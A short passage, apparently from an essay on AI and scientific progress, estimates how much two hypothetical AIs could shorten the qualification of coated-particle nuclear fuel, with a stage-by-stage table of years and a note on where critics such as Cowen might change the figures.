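The table gives a rough example of such an estimate for the coated-particle fuel programme. The first AI does expert work on a computer but has to use the existing laboratories and test reactor. The second also has robots and several spare test reactors, so it can irradiate both fuels at once. Apart from the full-power times, the figures for the two AIs are guesses.

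| Stage | Actual years | AI with existing equipment | AI with robots and spare reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first fuel and building the first test | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Irradiation at full power | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Reactor shut down or below full power | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Gap between the irradiations | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooling, examination and writing up | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Regulator's review | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
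| Total | 17.3 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

The first AI makes qualification 1.6 times as fast, and the second makes it 4.3 times as fast. This form of the estimate lets people who disagree say which figure they would change. Yudkowsky and Soares might assume that calculation could replace some of the irradiation, while Cowen might leave the regulator's review at 1.2 years. The two AIs differ most in the irradiation and the reactor's downtime, where the second saves 4.2 years through better equipment. Much of that saving could disappear if it had to build the spare reactors first.
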